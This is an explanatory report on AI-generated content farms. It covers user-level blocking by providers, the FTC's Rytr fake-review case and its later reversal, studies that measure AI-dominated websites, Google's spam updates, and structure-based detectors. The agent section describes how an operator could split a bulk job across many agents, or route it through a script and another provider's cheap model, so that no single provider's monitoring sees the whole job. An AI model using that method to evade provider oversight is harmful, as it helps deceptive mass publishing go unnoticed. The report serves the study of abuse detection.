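OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, creates a hashed identity from the identifier a developer supplies and passes the hashed version to providers that require one. All requests without an identifier share one identity for the developer's account, so a block caused by one user can affect everybody. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar feature that lets OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta act against a single user instead of a whole team.

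Honest resellers have a good reason to send identifiers, because OpenAI can block an entire organisation after repeated violations, and a writing tool has little to sell without access to a model. The reseller is best able to count a farm's requests, but it also earns money from the farm, which pays for a subscription and may well buy the most expensive plan.

Blocking one user is safer for a tool's other customers, but a mistake can be hard to undo. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. In its documentation, the current reason for such blocks is suspicious biological or chemical activity, not spam. If OpenAI extended them to content farms, a wrongly blocked copywriter could not get the same identifier unblocked on appeal.

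### When an agent does the whole job

An agent can see much more than a model that answers separate calls. Suppose an operator gives an agent a spreadsheet of 300 household questions, the login for a website and an instruction to fill the site by Friday. The agent finds the kettle question on line 212, among 299 others. It writes an article, uploads it through the site's publishing software and moves to the next line.

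The session now contains the keyword list, the writing loop and the publishing step. The publishing step is especially useful because it gives the site's address, which the provider usually lacks, so a reviewer no longer has to search the web for the articles. The agent may also see whether anybody checks drafts before publication, whether the site has other pages on the same questions, and who is named as the author.

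The agent can also look at the rest of the site, as Google's raters open several pages before they judge one. If a retailer has asked for 300 product pages, the agent can check that the shop sells the products. If the operator has asked for 300 reviews by a "kitchen editor", the agent may find that the editor appears nowhere else on the site and that the instructions include a prompt for generating her portrait. A large number of pages can still be honest work, but the agent has evidence about purpose that a single request for an article would not provide.

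An agent can also ask about purpose more easily than a model answering an automated call, because a person usually sets up the agent's task and is there to answer questions at the start. A question asked overnight, after the 150th article, would hold up the job for hours. It therefore makes sense for the agent to inspect the spreadsheet and the site, and raise any concerns, before it begins.

Records from hosted agents can outlast ordinary API logs. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, until the customer deletes them. According to its documentation, OpenAI does the same with data from its agents service. Neither service qualifies for ordinary zero retention. But an operator can delete the sessions or run the agent on their own computers. In Anthropic's self-hosted version, the customer stores the transcripts.

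An operator can also divide the job so that no agent sees all of it. One agent might read the spreadsheet and give each of 300 others a single question. The agent working on the kettle would then see only its own question, as the ordinary assistant did at first. The provider could still connect the sessions if they ran on the same account.

A cheaper method is to have the agent write a script that reads the spreadsheet, sends each question to an inexpensive model and uploads the answers, much as Williams-Cook's script did for 10,000 video games. The agent's session contains the list and the code but none of the articles, so it looks like a programming task, which is one of the most common uses of Claude. The agent could still ask what the script is for. If the inexpensive model belongs to another provider, that provider handles each article as a separate API call and never sees the list or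 the code.

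## Subscriber counts as evidence in the Rytr case

A company that sells a writing tool can count what each customer orders. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, built a case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, largely on such counts. The FTC accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to write fake reviews, and Rytr settled. A year later, under different commissioners, the FTC had the same numbers but concluded that the complaint had never described a violation, so it cancelled the settlement.

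### A few words in, a detailed review out

The FTC's *Complaint* describes Rytr as a service with 43 "use cases", including emails, blogs, articles and product descriptions. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text with all of them. In April 2021 Rytr added a use case called "Testimonial & Review". The user chose a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", typed a name and a title, and asked for one, two or three versions.

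Rytr's model made up details that users hadn't supplied. One user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo", and got a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another typed "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and got a review written as if by a roofer who had used the company for over two years.

According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had generated more than 10,000 reviews each, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. The larger groups presumably include the smaller ones. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving companies. Together, the top 24 must therefore have generated at least 342,000 reviews.

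The handbag subscriber averaged about 1,260 reviews a day. Nobody buys and tries that many bags and watches in a day, or has time to correct that many reviews. A determined person could have generated them without a script, since at three versions per request they would take about 420 requests, or one every 70 seconds of an eight-hour day.

### The two charges

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Rytr itself had not told shoppers anything false, so the FTC used a doctrine called means and instrumentalities, under which a company can break the law by equipping others to deceive. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, but their customers did not.

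The other charge was unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC argued that fake reviews take sales from honest businesses and lead people to waste money, and that readers cannot tell them from real ones. Both charges relied heavily on the FTC's claim that the review feature had "no or de minimis" legitimate use, meaning none or too little to matter.

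The commission approved the settlement in December 2024 by three votes to two. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose, and was to last at least 20 years. Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court examined them. The ban did not cover Rytr's blog and article tools, which would have been more useful to a content farm.

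### The case against Rytr

Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer group, gave the fullest defence of the FTC's action. It argued that a false review was by far the most likely result of using the tool as designed, not just a possible misuse. A customer review is meant to describe the customer's own experience, but the form had hardly any room to enter it. Rytr's website advertised reviews in four easy steps that did not include editing, yet an honest user would have had to replace most of the invented details with real ones, so the tool would have saved little work.

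Another group, Truth in Advertising (2024), asked who would pay for such a feature. Ordinary shoppers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, while a dishonest company can profit greatly from fake ones. Rytr's marketing appeared to be aimed at companies, marketers and entrepreneurs.

The complaint did not identify any published review. Consumer Reports replied that the complaint did not need to, because the law covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. It compared Rytr to Qchex, a service that let customers create cheques on any bank account number without adequate checks that the account was theirs. The FTC successfully sued Qchex for failing to prevent a foreseeable fraud.

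Consumer Reports also thought that Rytr knew enough to be liable. In its reading, a supplier is liable if it knows or "has reason to know" that its product may deceive people, and Rytr's records showed thousands of reviews for similar products. One subscriber had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. Rytr should therefore have limited how many reviews one user could generate, at least for the same product, and watched for abuse.

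Three consumer and privacy groups asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict output when prompts were clearly meant for bulk reviews. The FTC (2024) declined, saying that the ban was broad enough. It told critics that the case rested on Rytr generating unlimited, detailed reviews from minimal input, and that merely offering a review generator would not break the law. So even the commissioners who brought the case did not establish a duty to monitor volume.

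### The dissents

Two commissioners voted against the case from the start. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that almost any writing tool, including pencils, paper and word processors, can produce a fake review. He cited the Supreme Court's decision that selling video recorders did not infringe copyright, because people could also use them lawfully. He also argued that punishing a company for a product that helps people write threatens free speech.

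Ferguson accepted that the FTC may act against a product whose only real use is to break the law, such as the punch boards made for illegal lotteries in earlier cases. He wrote that he might have supported the complaint if Rytr's tool were such a product. But the complaint contained no facts showing that the review feature had no honest use, and he thought it had an obvious one, since many people find reviews hard to write and could correct a draft before posting it.

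For products with both lawful and unlawful uses, he would require evidence that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do. In a case he cited, a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company that used it to mislead buyers. The clockmaker was liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the difference between a draft and a posted review. She asked why Rytr would offer up to three versions to compare if it expected people to post its text blindly. Even a wrong detail might help, because a dog owner who read in a draft that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her own dog's shedding had got worse, and say so.

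Holyoak also found gaps in the numbers. The complaint did not say over what period most subscribers had generated their reviews, so a hundred reviews could have been spread over years. The unlimited plan covered every kind of text, so it did not show that Rytr wanted people to produce unlimited reviews. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that several of the high-volume examples "seem likely to have been fake if used", but she objected that nothing showed anybody had used them.

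The software industry worried about how far the FTC's reasoning would extend. In its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, pointed out that a subscriber could just as easily get a fake review from Rytr's "Email" tool. Consumer Reports had asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington, and it complied. Consumer Reports argued that a general assistant deserves different treatment, because restrictions do more harm when a product has so many good uses, but that its developers should still take some measures against fake reviews.

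The comparison with pencils is weaker than it looks because Rytr's model supplied the false part of the review, a shinier coat that the shampoo user never mentioned. Holyoak answered, correctly, that users chose the tone and decided whether to post, but the tool was still hardly neutral. This does not show whether a shopper ever read the review, and the dissenters were right about the complaint on that point.

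### Why the FTC reversed itself

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American AI. The AI Action Plan that followed in July told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. By December the commission had only two members, Ferguson, now chairman, and Mark Meador. They voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr settlement, with the company's consent. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, counts only a handful of times in 25 years that the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative, and the agency nearly always modified those orders instead of cancelling them.

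The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which supplying the means to deceive can be illegal. The first is when a supplier provides deceptive marketing material of its own, which the complaint did not allege Rytr had done. The second is when the product is inherently deceptive, which a tool with legitimate uses is not. The third is when the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law.

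The order says the subscriber counts are the closest the complaint comes to alleging that Rytr knew subscribers were using the reviews illegally. But the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known this, or that anyone had published the reviews. The unfairness charge failed for similar reasons. The commissioners found too little evidence of likely injury and no adequate comparison of harms and benefits.

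The order is less convincing on legitimate uses. It says that the complaint acknowledges such uses, including "an editable first draft of a review", but the paragraph it cites says only that Rytr generates genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little effort. That would be as useful to someone faking reviews as to an honest customer. The commissioners did not need this supposed admission, because the FTC had to support its claim that the feature had almost no honest use, and the complaint mostly just asserted it.

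Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, said in the *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) that the decision "puts tech company profits over people".

### What the records prove

Rytr's records are good evidence of bulk generation, and the inputs make some accounts look much worse than the totals do. One subscriber generated hundreds of reviews for services that included garage-door repair companies in 13 cities, among them Seattle, Tucson and Grand Rapids. A real customer is unlikely to need garage doors repaired in that many cities. The same subscriber generated hundreds more reviews for inputs such as "this garage door repair company".

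A marketing agency is the usual innocent explanation for this sort of pattern in ordinary articles, but with reviews that explanation makes matters worse. An agency may write a garage company's web pages, but a review it invents in the voice of a satisfied customer is fake, however respectable the client. Similarly, the subscriber whose email matched the reviewed business might have wanted a few sample reviews to test a web page's design, but it is hard to see why a business would need thousands.

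Still, a generated review deceives nobody until somebody else reads it. The FTC could have searched review sites for distinctive sentences from Rytr's output, much as OpenAI matched its model's tweets to posts on X, but the complaint reports no such search. A match would have shown that a review was published. To show deception, the FTC would also have needed evidence that the review was false, for example that the supposed customer had never hired the company.

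The complaint also does not allege that anyone wanted to manipulate search rankings. The alleged victims were shoppers and honest competitors, so the case is only indirect evidence about content farms. It shows how much of a case a regulator could build from volume and suspicious inputs when it had little information about what happened to the text.

### Why a review request is more suspect than an article request

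An article on descaling a kettle can be accurate whoever asks for it, but a review that begins "I've had this kettle for a year" is false unless the person posting it has had it that long. Truth in Advertising notes that the FTC's endorsement guidelines require reviews to come from genuine users and reflect their honest experience.

An assistant can therefore learn something from a single review request that it could not learn from a single article request: whether it has to invent the experience being described. If a user writes that a kettle boils quickly but the lid began to stick after three months, and asks for a short review, the assistant is, as far as it can tell, helping to word a real experience. If the user supplies only the kettle's name, the assistant has to invent the experience.

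One such request is still not proof. A web designer may need filler for a page that isn't live yet, and a teacher may want examples of fake reviews for a class. Others may want a draft to correct, as the dissenters suggested. But an assistant can help most of these people by asking what happened or leaving gaps for the details, instead of inventing a customer. An article about limescale rarely raises this issue unless its author claims first-hand experience, such as having tested twelve kettles.

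### What remains open for providers

The reversal lifted the ban on Rytr and shows that, as the present FTC reads the law, large subscriber counts alone do not make a toolmaker liable. But the reversal is not a court ruling, and a later commission could return to the earlier view. Hogan Lovells also expects that state regulators may bring more cases.

Under the order, a supplier is still liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive. Consumer Reports used nearly the same standard, so the disagreement is mostly about how much evidence gives a company "reason to know". The order finds that thousands of reviews were not enough on the facts alleged, but does not specify what would have been. This may discourage toolmakers from investigating how customers use their products, since an investigation could produce the knowledge that makes them liable.

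A toolmaker also needs much less evidence to question a customer than a regulator needs to punish the toolmaker. Rytr could have emailed its 24 heaviest users to ask what the reviews were for. If all 24 had been paying $29 a month at the same time and had left in protest, Rytr would have lost $696 a month. Its revenue was $3.8 million in the year to May 2023, or over $300,000 a month.

The FTC has continued to pursue businesses that use fake reviews. A rule against them took effect in October 2024, and on the day of the Rytr reversal the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two lawsuits from October 2026. In one, the FTC alleges that Digital Forensics, a company selling help to victims of sexual blackmail, had employees post fake reviews and paid other people,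 including rideshare drivers, to write more. The drivers allegedly photographed the company's paperwork in different places to suggest that it had done work there.

In the other, the FTC alleges that GovAssist, a passport-services company, promoted fabricated reviews that appeared on an outside platform. The agency did not say who wrote them, and did not accuse GovAssist of breaking the new rule, whose fake-review provisions cover only those who write, create, buy or sell such reviews. Both cases involve reviews that allegedly reached the public, and the case against Rytr lacked evidence of that.

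It is less clear how the rule would apply to an AI provider. A model that makes up a dog owner's experience could arguably "create" the review. But the lawyer DiResta, in *FTC Consumer Review Rule Warning Letters Target A Digital Marketplace Cornerstone*, quotes a definition that requires a consumer review to have been submitted and published. Text that never left a subscriber's Rytr account would not meet it.

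## How much of the web is mass-produced, and how that was measured

The FTC could count what Rytr's subscribers generated but did not know what they published. Researchers who study the web can collect millions of published pages but cannot see who requested the text or why. Their studies mostly estimate how much of the web AI wrote. They provide less evidence about bulk production and very little about attempts to manipulate search rankings.

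*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to measure mass production across whole websites. Its system, also called DeGenTWeb, looks for AI-dominated sites, whose informational text comes mostly from a language model with little human input. Such a site can belong to anyone, including a plumber who had a model write the pages about boilers.

### How DeGenTWeb judges a website

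To train and test the system, the researchers needed websites whose authorship they already knew. For human-written sites, they used 10,000 that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, had saved in October 2014, before language models were widely used by the public.

They then made AI versions of 1,172 of these old sites. A model described each page in 50 to 100 words and, in a fresh conversation, wrote a new page from the description alone. The menus, layout and footers stayed the same, so the system could not identify the AI versions by a modern design. The researchers rotated among eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also built 84 sites with the commercial AI website builders Wix and B12 to test the system on sites unlike its training examples.

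On another 328 sites, a model had rewritten human text. He and Govindan did not count these as AI-dominated, to avoid flagging people who write their own pages and use AI to polish them.

DeGenTWeb judges a site in five steps:

1. It extracts the main text of each page and drops menus and footers.
2. It keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) of ordinary prose. It discards a page if more than half of its text also appears elsewhere on the site. A site with fewer than 15 pages left gets no verdict.
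3. Binoculars, a free AI-text detector, scores 15 pages. It measures how well a language model predicts the text, relative to how well it predicts the word choices of a second model. Unusually predictable text gets a low score, which suggests that a model wrote it.
4. The system reduces the 15 scores to nine numbers, their 10th, 20th and so on up to 90th percentiles.
5. A simple classifier weighs the nine numbers and decides whether the site is AI-dominated.

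### How often it is wrong

The researchers trained the classifier on half of the old sites and half of their AI versions, then tested it on the rest, repeating this 30 times with different random halves. In nine out of ten rounds, it wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the AI versions. It missed one site from each website builder, slightly over 2% of the builders' sites. It wrongly flagged 0.61% of the polished sites.

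When few sites are AI-dominated, even a 1% false positive rate would be too high. If 5% of sites were AI-dominated and the system caught them all, about one flag in six would be wrong at that rate, compared with about one in 45 at a false positive rate of 0.12%.

One of the human-written sites flagged as machine-written hosts the Bible. The Bible appears so often in training data that language models predict it easily, and Binoculars therefore scores it as machine-written.

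The accuracy depends both on how many pages the system reads and on which ones:

| Pages per site | Which pages count | Human sites wrongly flagged | AI-dominated sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All filters applied | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 | Any English page | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| 15 | At least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| 15 | Also ordinary prose | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| 15 | Also mostly unique text | 0.12% | 1.5% |

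The system missed 15.2% of AI-dominated sites when it checked one page per site, and 1.5% when it checked 15. Most of the improvement came from the first five pages. But 15 pages selected only for being in English were little better than a single well-chosen page.

When Binoculars fails on one page of a site, it also seems more likely to fail on the site's other pages, so 15 pages provide less evidence than 15 independent ones would. On its own, Binoculars recognises about 87% of the pages on AI-dominated sites. If its mistakes were independent, a simple majority vote over 15 pages would miss about 1 site in 4,500, but DeGenTWeb misses about 1 in 67. The comparison is rough because DeGenTWeb doesn't use a majority vote. The mistakes may cluster because the same model wrote all of a site's pages in the same style.

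### What it found

He and Govindan sampled about 1.3 million of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January 2020 and July 2026. Of the sampled sites, 117,069, or 9%, had 15 pages that passed the filters. Of these sites, 7.3% were AI-dominated.

The share is much higher among newer sites. The researchers dated each site by its earliest archived page in their sample. Among sites that first appeared in late 2022, 2.0% were AI-dominated. The share reached 25.0% for sites from early 2025, dipped, and stood at 20.9% for the 2,839 sites from early 2026. The 20.9% describes only new sites, so it does not mean that AI dominates a fifth of all websites.

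To find out what searchers encounter, in 2025 the researchers sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries taken from wikiHow article titles. They could judge 18,169 of the sites in the top 20 results, and 13.6% of those were AI-dominated. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the first ten results led to such a site. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 against 11. The study has no equivalent figure for Google, whose search API, unlike Bing's, did not return the same results as its website.

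Two thirds of the AI-dominated sites in Bing's results existed before 2023. Some owners had revived a dormant address. For instance, CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997 and later carried blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

Other sites switched from human to AI writing and apparently began publishing faster. Among sites with a steady earlier record, the Internet Archive captured 2.3 times as many new pages from the typical AI-dominated site after ChatGPT's launch as before it, compared with 0.7 times as many for sites not dominated by AI writing. These captures are only a proxy for what a site publishes. On RAMIndustries.com, every car-maintenance guide opened with a stray formatting marker that a model had almost certainly left in its answer, and evidently nobody had corrected the guides before they went online.

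### Why the true figures are probably higher

He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models. DeGenTWeb worked well on the Wix sites from April 2025. After Wix overhauled its website builder in September 2026, the system flagged none of the 67 new sites that the researchers made with the updated builder.

They also made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site made with Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 or any of the three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-6.1 Sol. It missed most of the Claude Sonnet 5.5 sites but detected most of those made with the other three models, which included DeepSeek V3.2.

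Pangram, a commercial product, is a better detector, and with it the system identified all the new Wix sites. But judging 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, while Binoculars did it for about $300. The researchers suspect that the apparent fall from 25.0% to 20.9% in late 2025 only reflects more site owners having moved to models that Binoculars can't recognise.

A count of AI-dominated sites can also miss those that are switching to AI, because they may still have too much older human writing to qualify. The researchers compared 34,172 sites' pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch. The later text was clearly more machine-like on 14.0% of the sites, compared with only about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates at random.

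The lower bound applies only to sites the system can judge. A local plumber's five-page site, for example, is too small to judge, and the share of AI text among such sites could be higher or lower.

### Who runs these sites

The researchers had a language model sort 10,070 AI-dominated sites and 13,851 others by type. The table gives each type's share, calculated from their counts.

| Type of site | AI-dominated sites | Other sites |
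|---|---|---|
| Services, such as contractors and clinics | 36% | 29% |
| Editorial | 29% | 23% |
| Online shops | 14% | 10% |
| Affiliate | 10% | 6% |
| Online software | 3% | 3% |
| Personal or organisational | 2% | 20% |
| Other | 6% | 8% |

The largest group of AI-dominated sites is service businesses, including many heating and plumbing contractors. Services, shops and software companies together make up 53% of these sites, and they have something of their own to sell. A plumber's site written by a model doesn't cheat anyone if the advice is sound and the plumber does the work. A content farm would more likely be among the editorial and affiliate sites, which make up 39%, but that group would also include honest magazines and product reviewers.

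In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of AI-dominated sites had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or carrying ads, compared with 59.9% of other sites. AI-dominated sites were also less likely to try to bring readers back. Across both samples, 3.1% had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and 2.3% used newsletter and similar tools, compared with 7.1%. Both gaps appeared within every type of site, so the scarcity of personal blogs among AI-dominated sites doesn't explain them.

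He and Govindan conclude that AI-dominated sites tend to make money from one-off visits. That fits content farms, but also ordinary businesses such as plumbers, which have little use for newsletter subscribers.

### Sites with the same owner

Shared ownership is better evidence of a content farm. A site with ads from Google's AdSense service carries an ID for the account that receives the ad money, so if two sites have the same ID, their ad money goes to the same person or company. Among AI-dominated sites, 17.3% shared an ID with another site, compared with 8.8% of other sites. The true rates are probably higher, because a sample of the web will miss many of an owner's other sites.

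The largest group had 18 AI-dominated sites, each devoted to a narrow subject such as eggs. Each site credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites hold more than 290,000 posts, which would take someone writing ten a day almost 80 years. For this group, the researchers had good evidence of bulk production and deception, and they think the likely aim was to collect as many ad views as possible.

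They found other groups by looking for sites built with identical software. This is weaker evidence, since about a third of the 270 groups used the same software as sites that were not AI-dominated. But one group of 32 sites looked identical and shared distinctive code. None had ads or affiliate links, and all linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network through which site owners pay for links to raise their search rankings. This is the study's clearest evidence of an attempt to manipulate rankings.

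One of the 32 was stongle.com, a site about gemstones. It is also among the blogs that He and Govindan mention as having no clear way of making money, alongside sites about birds and crystals. On its own it could pass for a hobby site, and its role became apparent only when they grouped it with the other 31.

A provider can't use these results as its base rate. A survey of websites counts the owner of 18 sites 18 times, but that owner may be a single customer. No study traces pages back to the requests that produced them, either, so the 290,000 posts could have come from one API account, fifty chat accounts or a model on the owner's own computer.

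### Why other studies give different numbers

Two other studies from 2026 count pages instead of sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers all languages and estimates that about 24% of pages in August contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of English pages, puts the share at 10% in July.

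| | He and Govindan | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Bestvater and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Website | Page | Page |
| Sample | 117,069 sites with 15 usable English pages | 5.1 million pages in all languages | 490,000 English pages |
| What counts | Mostly AI text, with little human input | AI-generated or AI-edited text | Text that AI wrote or substantially edited |
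| Detector | Binoculars, over 15 pages | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | Open Pangram, uncorrected |
| Latest figure | 20.9% of new sites | About 24% of all pages | 10% of all pages |

The 20.9% and 24% figures are close largely by coincidence. The first covers only new sites and leaves out human writing that AI has polished, while the second covers old and new pages and includes AI-edited text.

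The 24% is also an attempt to undo the detectors' mistakes. If a detector's error rates are known, the true share of AI pages follows from the share it flags:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Open Pangram, a free version of the commercial detector, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text. It caught 72% of the AI texts in one benchmark. If it flagged 27% of today's English pages, the true share would be (27 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or about 33%. The study's full model also lets the error rates vary with language, page length and type of domain.

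This correction assumes that the flags on old pages were mistakes. The researchers checked this by running commercial Pangram on 20,100 of these pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged, so the assumption looks sound.

By the study's own estimate, its second detector, Binoculars, flags AI text on ordinary web pages hardly more often than it flags human text, so the 24% depends mainly on Open Pangram. This is also a reason for caution about DeGenTWeb, which relies on Binoculars. However, DeGenTWeb discards unsuitable pages first and combines the scores from 15 pages instead of using a yes-or-no result for each.

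According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, growth has accelerated from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. This makes it more likely that DeGenTWeb's figures dipped because the detector was failing, not because sites were using less AI.

Nearly four fifths of the increase came from domains that few important sites link to. These domains may well include content farms, but they also include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected domains and 27.5% of pages from the least connected.

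The gap between the two page studies is harder to explain. Both used Open Pangram, but one estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August, while the Pew study puts the figure at 10% of English pages a month earlier. Correcting for missed pages would close only a little of the gap. The Pew researchers' version of the test flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, far below the other study's 4.5% for old English pages, which suggests that they used a stricter cut-off. Much of the gap may therefore come from how much AI editing each study required before counting a page.

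Estimates also depend on which pages are counted. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch.

Industry estimates can be higher. Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO software, reported in 2025 that 74% of new pages include AI content, but that could count pages with a single AI-written paragraph. He and Govindan object that earlier studies, including Ahrefs's, used either detectors of unknown accuracy or samples that do not represent the web.

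### Google's spam updates in 2026

Google can act against pages made in bulk to manipulate rankings without knowing how common AI text is. It runs automated spam detection constantly and calls a notable improvement to it a spam update. It released four in 2026, in March, June, August and September, compared with one in all of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*. The June and August updates each took less than three days, and the September update ran from 24 September to 8 October.

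Search Engine Roundtable's *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists no fifth spam update. Google completed a core update, a broader change to its ranking systems, on 24 November and has announced another for December.

Google has said little officially about what the spam updates did. It described the June and September updates as "normal" and did not name a kind of spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) reports that Google also would not say what share of searches the September update affected. These statements do not establish that Google was targeting AI-written pages.

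At a conference that Google held in Barcelona from 30 September to 2 October, Gary Illyes of Google warned that scaled content was becoming more of a problem than link spam, which is bought or artificial links meant to raise a page's ranking. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) took the remark from a recap by John Campbell, who also wrote that Google was releasing more spam updates because there was so much more new content.

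Campbell's recap gives no figures for the comparison with link spam. Scaled content could have overtaken link spam because it grew, or because Google has become better at cancelling the effect of bought links.

John Mueller, also of Google, compared mass-produced AI content with older tricks such as hiding white text on a white background. In Search Engine Roundtable's *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, he said such methods can work until search systems learn to recognise them.

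Site owners have offered more specific explanations, on much weaker evidence. After the August update, one person on X suggested that Google had demoted sites that publish automatically with AI coding agents, and wondered whether it was detecting a hidden AI label in the text, but admitted that the sample was small. Search Engine Journal quoted members of a private Facebook group who said their AI-written pages had gained.

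In June, several site owners who insisted they did not spam reported losing 10% to 80% of their traffic, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026). Some of their sites may have been false positives, but others may have had pages that Google counts as spam and the owners do not.

The SEO consultant Lily Ray had better data on the November core update. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026) describes her chart of six sites, each with a section that repeated one template thousands of times, such as a page for every area code. These sections quickly lost visibility in search, while the sites' main product pages held steady. Ray selected the six sites and did not name them, so her chart can't show how common this was. But the sites belonged to businesses that sold their own products and published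 mass-produced pages alongside their product pages.

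## Tests of whether the text itself gives a content farm away

If the text alone could show that a page came from a content farm, search engines wouldn't need to compare sites and AI providers wouldn't need to compare accounts. Researchers have tested whether AI text has a typical structure, whether a hidden watermark can identify it, and whether people can agree on what makes it bad. Structure and watermarks are evidence of AI authorship. Quality is closer to what Google objects to, but is much harder to measure.

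### A test on company blogs

Detectors that rely on wording can fail when somebody rewords the text, which many free tools do automatically. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) therefore looked at a post's structure, meaning which points it makes, in what order and with what evidence. The method came from an earlier study of AI-written fiction.

Madler collected 2,250 posts from the blogs of 268 companies that sell to other businesses, using web archive copies made between 2008 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. For each post, a model wrote a brief that the post could have answered, including what the company sold. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then each wrote a new post from every brief, producing 11,250 AI posts.

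Another model answered a fixed set of multiple-choice questions about each post, such as whether it states its main point before the first section. After Madler removed the questions about writing style, 176 structural features remained. Madler trained a classifier to identify human-written posts from the answers, then tested it on posts from 38 companies that were not in the training data.

The classifier scored 97.0 on a measure called macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, the two measures that Google reported for its video system, into one number for each category:

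F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for human posts and the F1 for AI posts, giving the two groups equal weight even though five out of six posts were AI-written. A classifier that labelled every post as AI would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 45.

The table breaks down the score, using Madler's counts of the classifier's errors.

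| Posts | Number | Classified correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 290 | 270 | 96.8% | 93.1% | 94.9 |
| AI | 1,450 | 1,441 | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.0 |

The classifier wrongly labelled 20 of the 290 human posts as AI, a false positive rate of 6.9%. Nearly 99% of its AI labels were correct, but only because AI posts were common in the test. If one company post in ten were AI-written, about 62% of the AI labels would be correct. A stricter cut-off would probably avoid many of these false positives, since the classifier ranked the posts almost perfectly from most to least AI-like.

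### What the classifier picked up

A classifier that used only nine features still scored 90.1. Madler calls the typical AI post a "tidy, self-announcing blog post". An AI article on descaling a kettle might open by claiming that limescale wastes electricity, then announce three ways to remove it. It might also contrast modern descalers with old-fashioned scrubbing, explain everything in a confident corporate voice, and finish by repeating its opening claim. Human posts more often lacked these signposts, mentioned specific dates or periods, and were shorter than 800 words.

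To test whether the classifier still worked after rewording, Madler had each model edit its own test posts phrase by phrase, keeping every claim, fact and link. The edits removed an average of 73% of a post's 13-word sequences. The classifier then missed 18 of the 1,450 AI posts, up from 9, and its score fell only from 97.0 to 96.1.

The test's design partly explains this robustness. A model that edits one phrase at a time and must keep every claim will mostly leave the order of the argument alone. A farm operator could instead tell the model to skip the outline and the closing summary, which would remove some of the strongest signs. The study did not test such instructions or the commercial "humanizer" tools people use to evade detectors.

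The study also doesn't show that structure works better than wording for detection. Two word-level detectors scored a perfect 100 on the unedited posts. Madler cites earlier research in which such detectors failed on reworded text, but reports how well detection worked after rewording only for the feature-based classifiers.

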